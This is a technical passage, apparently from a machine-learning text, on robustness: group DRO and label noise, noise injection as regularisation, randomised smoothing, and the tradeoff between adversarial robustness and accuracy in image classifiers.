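With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero and there was hardly any worst group to emphasise. With a strong penalty on large parameters, or with early stopping, the network can no longer fit every example, and under ERM it fits the small groups poorly.

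Comparing the two methods under the same restraint exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the restraint lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image tasks. Switching from ERM with standard settings to restrained group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 24.6 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.7. On CelebA the gain is 47.2 points and the loss is 3.0, and on MultiNLI the gain is 12.0 and the loss is 1.1. The switch is worthwhile if the worst group matters, but group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and someone has to know in advance which groups to record.

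### When the worst-fitted examples are errors

Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the model has learned the right answers, so the mislabelled examples have the highest losses. CVaR then trains on a set in which 25% of the labels are wrong if α = 20%, and 50% are wrong if α = 10%.

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) makes the more general point that the worst distribution in DRO typically pushes outliers further out, which magnifies the influence that robust statistics tries to limit. If the loss has no upper limit and the worst case can move a small share of the probability anywhere, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model. The paper shows that restricting the worst case to distributions that good data could plausibly follow restores resistance to outliers, so someone has to state beforehand how unusual a real case can be.

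Zhai and colleagues trained models on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) had lower average and worst-group accuracy than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining examples. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM's accuracy fell only slightly, but DRO's fell much further and became unstable again.

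*Contextures* (2025), which discusses the same experiments, objects that examples with high losses need not be outliers. The objection is reasonable here because two defendants with the same record may behave differently. Some of the 1,000 examples were therefore probably outcomes that nobody could have predicted, rather than errors or members of a neglected group, and emphasising these is no more useful than emphasising wrong labels. The results with flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew which examples were wrong.

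Li and colleagues compared methods on data with both a rare class and wrong labels. In one version of an HIV-1 dataset, the common class had 20 examples for each one in the rare class. They trained on it once with the original labels and once after reshuffling 30% of them.

| Method | Rare class, original labels | Overall, original labels | Rare class, 30% reshuffled | Overall, 30% reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
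| ERM | 50.3% | 88.8% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 50.3% | 88.8% | 32.4% | 84.9% |
| DRO (robustly regularised risk) | 62.2% | 90.6% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 91.8% | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Tilt by class and by example | 83.6% | 92.1% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

DRO did better than ERM on the rare class with the original labels but far worse with the reshuffled ones. Generalised cross-entropy, which gives less weight to implausible labels, did not help the rare class with the original labels and helped only a little with the reshuffled ones. Emphasis was not always harmful, though. Focal loss gives more weight to examples to whose label the model assigns a low probability, and even with reshuffled labels it got more than twice as many rare examples right as ERM.

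The last row uses two tilts. Within each class, a tilt of −2 gives less weight to examples with high losses. Between classes, a tilt of +50 gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. This probably works because most examples recorded as rare are still correct after the reshuffling, so the wrong ones stand out within that class, and the class as a whole still has a high loss. By a short calculation, about 29% of the examples recorded as rare are wrong, compared with only 1.4% of those recorded as common. The method would not protect an unusual example within a class, because the negative tilt gives it less weight too.

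### Dropping the very worst examples

Zhai and colleagues propose a compromise called DORO, which ignores the very highest losses and emphasises the next highest. In each batch, it

1. computes the loss on every example and sorts them;
2. sets aside the share ε with the highest losses;
3. computes the DRO loss on the rest and updates the model to reduce it.

With a batch of 100, ε = 5% and α = 20%, the CVaR version of DORO sets aside the 5 examples with the highest loss and trains on the 19 with the highest loss among the remaining 95. The ranking changes as the model learns, so an example that DORO drops in one round may come back later. On the original COMPAS data, DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO.

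The developer has to choose ε, which the theory requires to be at least the true share of outliers, but that share is usually unknown. A high ε guards against errors but drops more real cases. Even with the right ε, the method works as intended only if the errors have higher losses than the rare cases. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, two rare kinds of skin lesion had higher losses than the errors, so a rule of this kind would tend to drop the lesions and then train harder on the errors.

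### Separating hard examples from wrong ones

Several methods judge examples by something other than their current loss. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) accounts for how often training has used each example by ranking examples on the lower end of a confidence interval for the loss. Suppose two images both have an average loss of 2, but training has used one 50 times and the other twice. The second image has a wider interval with a lower bottom end, so the method tries training on that image. If its loss then falls readily, the label is probably right. When the label is wrong, though, the trial trains the network on an error.

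*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) claims that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, whereas examples from small groups have consistently high ones, so a rule that keeps choosing the highest losses will choose the small groups more steadily. With 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, its method did better than a variant that emphasised random examples, so choosing by loss still helped despite the noise. This result doesn't establish the explanation, because CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size and no marked minority groups. The explanation also fits poorly with Forouzesh and Thiran's finding that networks learn both kinds of example late.

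Knowing who labelled an example can show more directly whether to ignore or emphasise it. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 answered at random. They gave each annotator a weight that fell as the total loss on that person's labels rose. Accuracy reached 82.5%, as high as when they removed the random annotators' labels. A careful annotator who labels a few strange images still has a low loss overall, so those images keep their weight. It would be harder to separate reliable annotators from unreliable ones if all of them were slightly careless.

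A small trusted dataset can also help determine how much weight each training example gets. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with a validation set that has correct labels and known groups, and build from it a reference mixture in which small groups have a large share. They then find the way to move the training data onto this mixture, without moving any between classes, that minimises the total squared distance between images in the feature space of a pretrained network. Each training example gets a score fᵢ, which measures how much this minimum total would rise if the example had more weight. Its final weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

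This is the same exponential formula as the tilt, with distance from trusted data in place of the loss. A waterbird on land gains weight because it resembles waterbirds on land in the reference mixture, while a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird loses weight because it resembles none of the trusted waterbirds. This assumes the pretrained features distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, including when the wrong labels are concentrated in small groups. An earlier method that corrects labels using an example's nearest neighbours gets much worse in that case, because many of the neighbours are also mislabelled.

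### Who loses when training discards high losses

Examples from minority groups are overrepresented among those with high losses. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) found that their share rises as the selection narrows to the highest losses. The paper uses this pattern to find minority examples and retrain on them, but a method that discards the highest-loss examples would remove them. Dropping the highest-loss 2% of the Waterbirds training set would remove 96 images, which could include all 56 images of waterbirds on land.

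Feldman and Zhang expect a similar effect from anything that limits memorisation, including methods that shrink models or shorten training. If a model fails to memorise one example, it loses little accuracy on a group with thousands of others, but it may learn nothing about a group with only that example.

Robust training can also leave confidence scores unreliable for a minority group. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task, with inverted images as a minority group making up 30% of the data, and tested three methods designed for noisy labels, including a robust loss. Calibration for the majority stayed steady until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but even a few wrong labels affected calibration for the minority. Overall calibration would partly hide this because the majority has more than twice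 as many images.

Some methods limit the damage by constraining which examples they discard. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) selects low-loss examples subject to fairness constraints. On synthetic data with flipped labels, its method was more accurate and fairer than both ordinary logistic regression and selection by loss alone. The constraints require group labels, so they don't protect people whose group is unrecorded.

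### A wheelchair moving backwards

Jutta Treviranus, in *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, describes how in 2015 she tested models designed to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with the case of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. By her account, every model would have driven on and run her friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models produced the same result with greater confidence.

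This is Treviranus's own report, not a controlled study, and she does not name the models or give the number of trials or any confidence figures. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* by Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) mentions a workshop participant's friend who uses her feet to push her wheelchair backwards, but Treviranus is a co-author, so it is not independent confirmation.

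Ordinary training would be expected to produce this outcome, however. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair user will move forwards by counting cases, starting from one imaginary case of each kind. After 8 people who all moved forwards, the estimate is 90%, and after 998 it is 99.9%. More data of the usual kind makes the model better on average, but also more certain of its wrong prediction for someone who moves backwards. If nobody in the data moved backwards, none of the methods above would help, because there would be no such example to emphasise. If there were one, it would matter a great deal whether the developers treated it as a rare case or a tracking error. Trewin and colleagues warn that data cleaning may remove people like this as presumed noise before training starts.

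Treviranus also describes an experiment she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve, so that people gain no advantage from being like everyone else and the model has to take account of the edges. She says systems that give weight to the edges adapt better to change and transfer better to new settings. But she calls the experiment "a very early model" and gives no measurements, so this too is a personal report.

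Discarding typical examples to emphasise unusual ones can also emphasise errors, and it leaves the model less data to learn from. Suppose a dataset has 980 typical people, 20 unusual ones and 5 wrong records that lie far from the rest. Keeping only 20 of the typical people raises the share of unusual people from 2% to 44%, but it also raises the share of wrong records from 0.5% to 11% and leaves 45 examples instead of 1,005. Weighting the unusual people more heavily would raise their share without discarding data, but it would give the wrong records just as much extra weight unless someone had checked them.

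Measurements support her more general claim that models serve people worse the further they are from the norm. *Centering the Margins* (2023) used about 20,600 online comments to test three kinds of model that detect toxic language. It classed the 5% of comments that mentioned the most unusual demographic groups or combinations of groups as outliers. Squared error was up to 70.4% higher on these than on the rest, and up to 68.4% higher on comments with unusual wording. These are the largest gaps across types of toxicity, and typical gaps were smaller. The study covered comments about people rather than decisions about them, and it did not test whether training the models differently would narrow the gaps.

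In that study, the outliers often revealed larger gaps than comparisons between demographic groups did. Trewin and colleagues explain that ordinary group comparisons can miss disabled people because these comparisons need enough people in each group and usually divide everyone into just two groups, which can hide differences among disabled people. For example, an inaccessible website may shut out someone who relies on a keyboard but make no difference to someone in a wheelchair. They recommend choosing people whose data look very different from the average, involving them from the start and testing the system on their cases. For Treviranus's friend, that would mean testing that the vehicle stops when a wheelchair crosses the road backwards.

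## What does adding random noise during training do to accuracy?

Noise injection adds new random noise to a network's inputs, weights or internal activations at each step of training. The labels stay the same, so the model learns to give the same answer for slightly different versions of each example. A little noise can leave accuracy on clean inputs unchanged or raise it, especially when training data are scarce. More noise lowers it, because the model can no longer use differences between inputs that are small compared with the noise.

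### A penalty on large weights

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write this sum as w·x. Now add noise ε to the inputs, with mean zero and variance s² for each input independently. The squared error becomes

(y − w·(x + ε))² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ε is zero on average. The last term averages to s² times the sum of the squared weights, |w|². Therefore

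average noisy loss = clean loss + s² · |w|²

Training on infinitely many noisy copies of the data gives the same model as training on the original data with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call this penalty ridge or Tikhonov regularisation. The equivalence is exact for a linear model with squared error, even if the noise isn't Gaussian.

Suppose that y = 2x exactly and that x² averages 1. The noisy loss is (2 − w)² + s²w², which is smallest at w = 2/(1 + s²). This weight is 1.98 for s = 0.1, 1.6 for s = 0.5 and 1 for s = 1. Because the data contain no errors, all of this shrinkage below 2 makes the model worse on clean inputs.

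If x² averages m instead of 1, noise with standard deviation s multiplies the weight by m/(m + s²), so the weights on inputs that vary little shrink the most. Suppose a model uses two uncorrelated features of an image, a broad shape with m = 1 and a fine texture with m = 0.01. Noise with s = 0.1 reduces the shape's weight by about 1% and the texture's by 50%.

### From linear models to networks

In 1995 Christopher Bishop extended the result to neural networks with small noise. For a network f with squared error, an expansion to second order gives

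average noisy loss ≈ (y − f)² + s² · |∇f|² − s² · (y − f) · ∇²f

where |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input, and ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives. The middle term penalises a network whose output changes quickly as its inputs change. Bishop could neglect the last term because, with unlimited data, the best prediction is the average answer for each input, and the errors y − f then cancel. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, recount an objection that An raised a year later. Noise also adds a term that depends on the errors of the fit, so it is not exactly equivalent to a penalty. With few examples, those errors need not cancel.

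When a model is trained with cross-entropy loss, small noise adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss around each input. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, checked whether this curvature predicts sensitivity to noise. They made ten noisy copies of each test image and counted how many the network classified correctly. The loss curved less on average around images with more correctly classified copies, in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

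However, curvature describes a function only near a given point, as *ProtoSeam* (2026) cautions in its analysis of noise added around the typical features of each class. Many networks consist of units that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. At a total input of −0.1, such a unit has no slope or curvature, so the formula predicts that noise will add no error. But if the correct output is zero, noise with a standard deviation of 1 often pushes the total above zero, and the average squared error is 0.43.

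The formula also assumes infinitely many noisy copies of each example. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses a fixed number of copies per example, in a two-layer network where only the second layer is trained. Without noise, the network can fit all its training data once it has as many hidden units as examples, but with ten noisy copies of each example it needs ten times as many units. As the number of copies grows, the effect of the noise approaches that of adding a weighted ridge penalty and changing each hidden unit's response. Simulations with 180 copies matched this closely. The analysis relies on an unproved conjecture, which Dhifallah and Lu support with simulations.

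### Why a little helps and more hurts

Shrinking a weight makes it too small on average, but also makes it vary less from one training set to another. Suppose the true slope is 1, x² averages 1, and the recorded answers contain errors with a variance of 4. With 20 examples, least squares estimates the slope with a mean squared error of 0.20. Adding input noise with a variance of 0.2 lowers this error to 0.17, while a variance of 1 raises it to 0.30. With 2,000 examples, the least-squares error is 0.002, and input noise with a variance of 0.2 raises it to 0.029. The best amount of noise therefore decreases as the training set grows.

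Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, added uniform noise up to a fixed limit, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Largest change to a pixel value in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| 0.01 | 91.9% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% |
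| 0.03 | 91.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% |

The gain at 0.01 is not statistically significant, but Siedel and colleagues found a significant gain on a simple dataset of 4,674 points in a plane. The best amount of noise cut the error of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 0.47% to 0.22%. Noise did not improve a model that copies the label of the nearest training point. That model already draws its boundary halfway between the classes, so there is little for noise to improve.

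Accuracy fell even when the noise was too small to make images of different classes overlap. The most similar pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differs by 0.21 in some pixel value, so noise of up to 0.106 cannot make them overlap. At that noise level, accuracy was already 5.6 points lower, a loss that a perfect learner could have avoided.

Noise can also stop a classifier from learning the label of an odd example. Suppose one image has a different label from 100 others, all at distance d from it. A very flexible classifier trained on endless copies with Gaussian noise will predict the label whose copies are densest at each point. At the odd image, copies of the others outnumber its own when 100 · exp(−d²/2s²) exceeds 1, which happens when s, the standard deviation of the noise, is more than about a third of d. The classifier then gives the odd image the others' label, whether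 the image was mislabeled or shows a rare but genuine case.

### Noise inside the network

The effect also depends on where the noise is added. In the linear model, adding noise of variance s² to the weights instead of the inputs adds s²|x|² to the average loss. This term doesn't depend on the weights, so the best fit stays the same. In a deep network, weight noise does change the best fit, because it penalises solutions that get much worse when the weights change slightly.

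Dropout switches off random activations. Antczak (2019), in *On Regularization Properties of Artificial Datasets for Deep Learning*, describes it as multiplicative noise, since it multiplies each activation by a random 0 or 1. A related method, DropConnect, does the same to individual weights. Suppose dropout keeps each input of a linear model with probability q and divides the surviving ones by q, so that the average stays the same. The average squared error then rises by

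[(1 − q)/q] · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this multiplies every weight by q. With q = 0.9, the weights for the broad shape and the fine texture both shrink by 10%, whereas additive noise shrank the texture weights much more than the shape weights. Antczak notes that networks also need longer training with dropout.

Noise in the gradients changes the path of training more than it changes the target. On a loss with curvature λ, a step of size α multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − αλ, so once λ exceeds 2/α, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. In *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), curvature rose to about 2/α during training and then swung widely around that value. Gaussian noise damped the swings. Steadier training may help accuracy, but this is a different benefit from tolerating noisy inputs.

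Mixup blends two training examples and their labels. An image made from 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Mixup therefore moves each example towards another real example instead of in a random direction, and it teaches the model to change its answer gradually between them. It also dilutes wrong labels, because a mislabelled image usually appears blended with another, but it dilutes rare, correctly labelled images in the same way.

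### Which other corruptions become easier

Training a network on one corruption may make it tolerate some others better and some worse. In tests on CIFAR-10, training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it under fog and changes of contrast. Yin and colleagues later explained this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

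Their explanation uses spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Speckle changes from pixel to pixel, so it has a lot of high frequency, while fog changes whole regions and is mostly low frequency. In natural photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them. By the formula m/(m + s²), training with noise reduces a model's use of high frequencies most. The model then copes better with speckle, and with blur that removes fine detail, but relies more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

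The same mechanism lowers accuracy on clean images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that augmentations which remove high-frequency features reduce it considerably. Yin and colleagues found that training on images with random low-frequency changes made accuracy under fog worse, perhaps because the changes made the images look unnatural.

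*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that mixing many kinds of alteration works better than relying on one. It highlights AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each image, although the gains it shows for AugMix are in some high and middle frequencies. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) instead tunes the strength of Gaussian noise, and leaves half of each batch clean to protect accuracy on clean images.

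The distribution of the noise also affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained networks on impulsive noise, which is mostly mild but has occasional extreme spikes, like the interference from a faulty sensor. These networks handled impulsive test noise better than networks trained on Gaussian noise, and did about as well or better on clean and Gaussian test data. The advantage was clearer for heartbeat and hand-movement recordings than for images, where limits on pixel values cut off the spikes. But the two sets of recordings have only 100 and 90 test examples, so a single example changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

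Nguyen and colleagues ran a more recent test with 1,897 photographs of dry, wet and icy roads. They report accuracy on test images with parts covered, lower resolution or masked stripes.

| Test images | Normal training | Noisy images only | Clean and noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts covered | 89.9% | 80.2% | 87.9% |
| Lower resolution | 92.4% | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Masked stripes | 84.4% | 76.2% | 88.0% |
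| Parts covered, plus Gaussian noise | 27.7% | 74.0% | 78.6% |

Training only on noisy images greatly improved accuracy when the test images were also noisy, but lowered it by 6 to 10 points when they were not. The loss at lower resolution doesn't fit the frequency explanation well, since reducing the resolution removes fine detail that such a network should hardly need. It may reflect a general loss of accuracy instead. Keeping clean images in the training set avoided most of the damage, so developers have little reason to leave them out.

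### Bringing noisy and clean images together

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that keeps the clean images and controls where the noisy ones end up inside the network. A network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The method computes the centre m_c of the features of the clean images in each class c. For a noisy copy with features q, it adds the penalty

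(max{0, |m_c − q| − δ})²

which is zero as long as the copy lies within a distance δ of the centre of its class. A similar penalty pulls clean images towards the same centre, and a third pushes the centres away from the boundaries between classes. Ordinary cross-entropy on clean images completes the loss.

An older method, stability training, trains the network to give each noisy copy the same features as its clean original. Nguyen and colleagues only require the copy's features to be near the right class, which leaves the network more freedom. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. All the methods that added noise during training used a standard deviation of 0.06, about 15 of the 255 steps between black and white.

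| Training | Clean accuracy | Test noise of 8 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.7% | 87.7% | 64.9% | 50.3% |
| Noisy images only | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 91.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Class-level alignment | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 89.4% |

Alignment matched the clean accuracy of normal training and was the most accurate method at every level of noise. But most of the protection came from training on noisy images. Mixing clean and noisy images gave nearly the same accuracy at 20 steps, though it lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

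Noise may still lower accuracy, even though this comparison doesn't show it. In a separate test, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the penalty on noisy copies but kept the penalties on clean images, clean accuracy reached 94.0%. If the other settings were the same, the clean-image penalties raised accuracy by 1.3 points and the noise penalty cancelled that gain. On SVHN, the equivalent figures are 96.6% without noise and 96.1% with it, compared with 95.7% for normal training.

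### Noise in language-model training

Noise for a language model usually goes into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) does this while training models to follow instructions. It adds a random value to each number in the embeddings, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the length of the text, d is the length of each embedding and α sets the strength. This scaling keeps the total size of the noise about the same for short and long texts.

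Adding noise while training LLaMA-2-7B on one standard set of instructions raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.8% to 64.7%. The score is the share of replies that another language model prefers to those of a reference system. The gain was not in accuracy, since scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The replies did become longer, which such judges tend to favour.

### A guarantee from a vote

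Training with noise does not guarantee that a model's prediction for a particular input will stay the same if the input changes slightly. Randomised smoothing can provide this guarantee by also using noise after training. The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and outputs the most common class. If a large enough majority of the copies fall in that class, no small change to the input can change the result, even one that an adversary chooses.

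Suppose that the noise has standard deviation s and that class A wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Now move the input by a distance r. The noisy copies move with it, so some points become more likely and others less. The points that lose the most probability are those furthest back, opposite to the direction of the move. A's share therefore falls the most if A occupies exactly the rear part of the space, on one side of a flat boundary. Only the position along the direction of the move then matters. The boundary lies s · Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original input, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. After the move, A's share is

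Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the worst arrangement, so the guarantee holds for every other one. With s = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.32. Doubling s would double R if the share of votes stayed the same, but more noise makes the copies harder to classify. If the doubled noise cuts the share to 70%, R falls to 0.26. The system must also estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8s.

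Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this guarantee and tested it on ImageNet. They trained a separate network for each noise level. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

| Noise s | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 2 |
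|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

An ordinary network of the same design gets about 76% of clean images right, so even the mildest noise here lowers accuracy by about 9 points. Much of this loss occurs because the classifier struggles to recognise noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reduced the loss by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before a strong standard classifier labelled it. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71%.

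Both systems need many passes through a network for each answer, and the guarantee covers only small changes. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows all of them to change by about a third of one brightness step, far less than fog changes a photograph.

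## Must protection against worst-case changes lower accuracy?

Protection against worst-case changes does not have to lower accuracy in every case. In some artificial problems, any protected classifier must lose accuracy however much data it has, but nobody has shown that this is true of recognising ordinary photographs. In practice, protection has usually lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an early robust network scored almost eight percentage points below an ordinary one on clean images. Larger networks and training sets have since cut the difference to about one point, but an attacker can still turn right answers into wrong ones on about a fifth of the images.

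### Training on the worst change

Random noise mostly cancels out across an image, but an attacker can change the pixels so that they all push the prediction the same way. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each value typically moves the total by 0.017. An attacker who can change each value by 0.03 can move the total by 0.92, 55 times as far.

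Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes by training it on the worst one for each example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the aim as

min over θ of the average over examples of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

where δ is the change to the input and Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. One common choice of Δ limits the change to any single value, often to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Another limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as randomised smoothing does. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever change in Δ the attacker picks.

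Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how to alter the image to raise the loss. The quickest method takes a single step,

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

where ε is the limit on each value. A stronger method takes several smaller steps and brings the change back within the limit after each one. Training then lowers the loss on the changed image, keeping its original label. The search starts again for every batch, because the worst change depends on the current parameters.

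Searching for worst-case changes makes training slow, and it can fail. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that one pass through CIFAR-10 took 133 seconds with a ten-step search and 20 seconds with a fast one-step variant. With the plain one-step method, accuracy under a stronger attack fell from 44% to zero between the 20th and 21st passes. The changes this method produced had become little more than random noise, so the network was no longer learning to resist an attacker. With ten steps, accuracy fell more slowly, from 47% after 30 passes to 32% after 200.

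Gradient steps cannot be applied directly to text, where an attacker swaps whole words and a typical film review has about 10³¹ possible versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. This gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss, and they train the network to minimize a weighted sum of that limit and the ordinary loss. Their models classified 75% of film reviews correctly under adversarial word swaps, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training that added altered copies of the reviews.

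### An example in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each example also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

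With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the weak features' average is then wrong 99.87% of the time.

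Combining the features more cleverly can't avoid the problem. In 5% of unattacked cases, the strong feature is wrong and usually contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes in only 1% of all cases, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the attacker can move the weak features so that the example looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier then gives the other class's label at least 80% of the time, so it is right in at most 20% of these cases, or 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5%, the attack makes both kinds of feature point to the wrong label.

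If p is the reliability of the strong feature and e is the clean error rate, the general limit is

robust accuracy ≤ e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 38% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

For a linear classifier, adversarial training finds this solution. A weak feature with weight w adds wη to the correct score on average, but the attacker can subtract wε. When ε is larger than η, the feature lowers the score on average under attack, so its best weight is zero. Training with random noise only shrinks such weights. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one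 ignored every pixel whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold.

The result holds with unlimited data and for any kind of classifier. It assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. Whether it applies to photographs depends on whether they contain useful information found only in such fragile features.

### Do photographs have the same problem?

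Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that protection against worst-case changes need not lower accuracy, because images from different classes differ by more than attacks usually change an image. In each of four datasets, they looked for the most similar pair of training images with different labels, measuring similarity by the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 this difference was 0.212, while attacks in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. On MNIST the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. On SVHN they were 0.094 and 0.031, after the researchers excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

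If every pair of inputs from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker changes a cat picture by less than r, the result is less than r from the original and more than r from every picture of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". On CIFAR-10, r is more than three times the size of the usual attack.

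This classifier requires every possible picture of every class. With a finite training set, the same rule gives each image the label of the nearest training image, and a photograph of a cat may well be closer to one of a dog in similar colours than to any of another cat. So the proof shows that a good classifier exists but not that anyone can learn it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible images, while their measurements cover only those in the datasets.

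This limitation matters because wide gaps between the images in a dataset cannot rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues argue that the example by Tsipras and colleagues does not describe real images because its classes are not strictly separated, since a normal distribution has no limits. But a sample from that example would easily pass the test used by Yang and colleagues, and the conflict would still be there. Among 50,000 data points with 10,000 weak features each, every pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over sixty times the allowed change of 0.06.

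*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) points out that people should be both accurate and robust, since a change of 8/255 is meant to be too small for them to notice. But Tsipras and colleagues note that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a model limited to what people can see would lose that advantage. Human vision makes a large unavoidable loss of accuracy on everyday photographs implausible, but it doesn't rule out a loss of a percentage point or two.

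### A loss that more data can reduce

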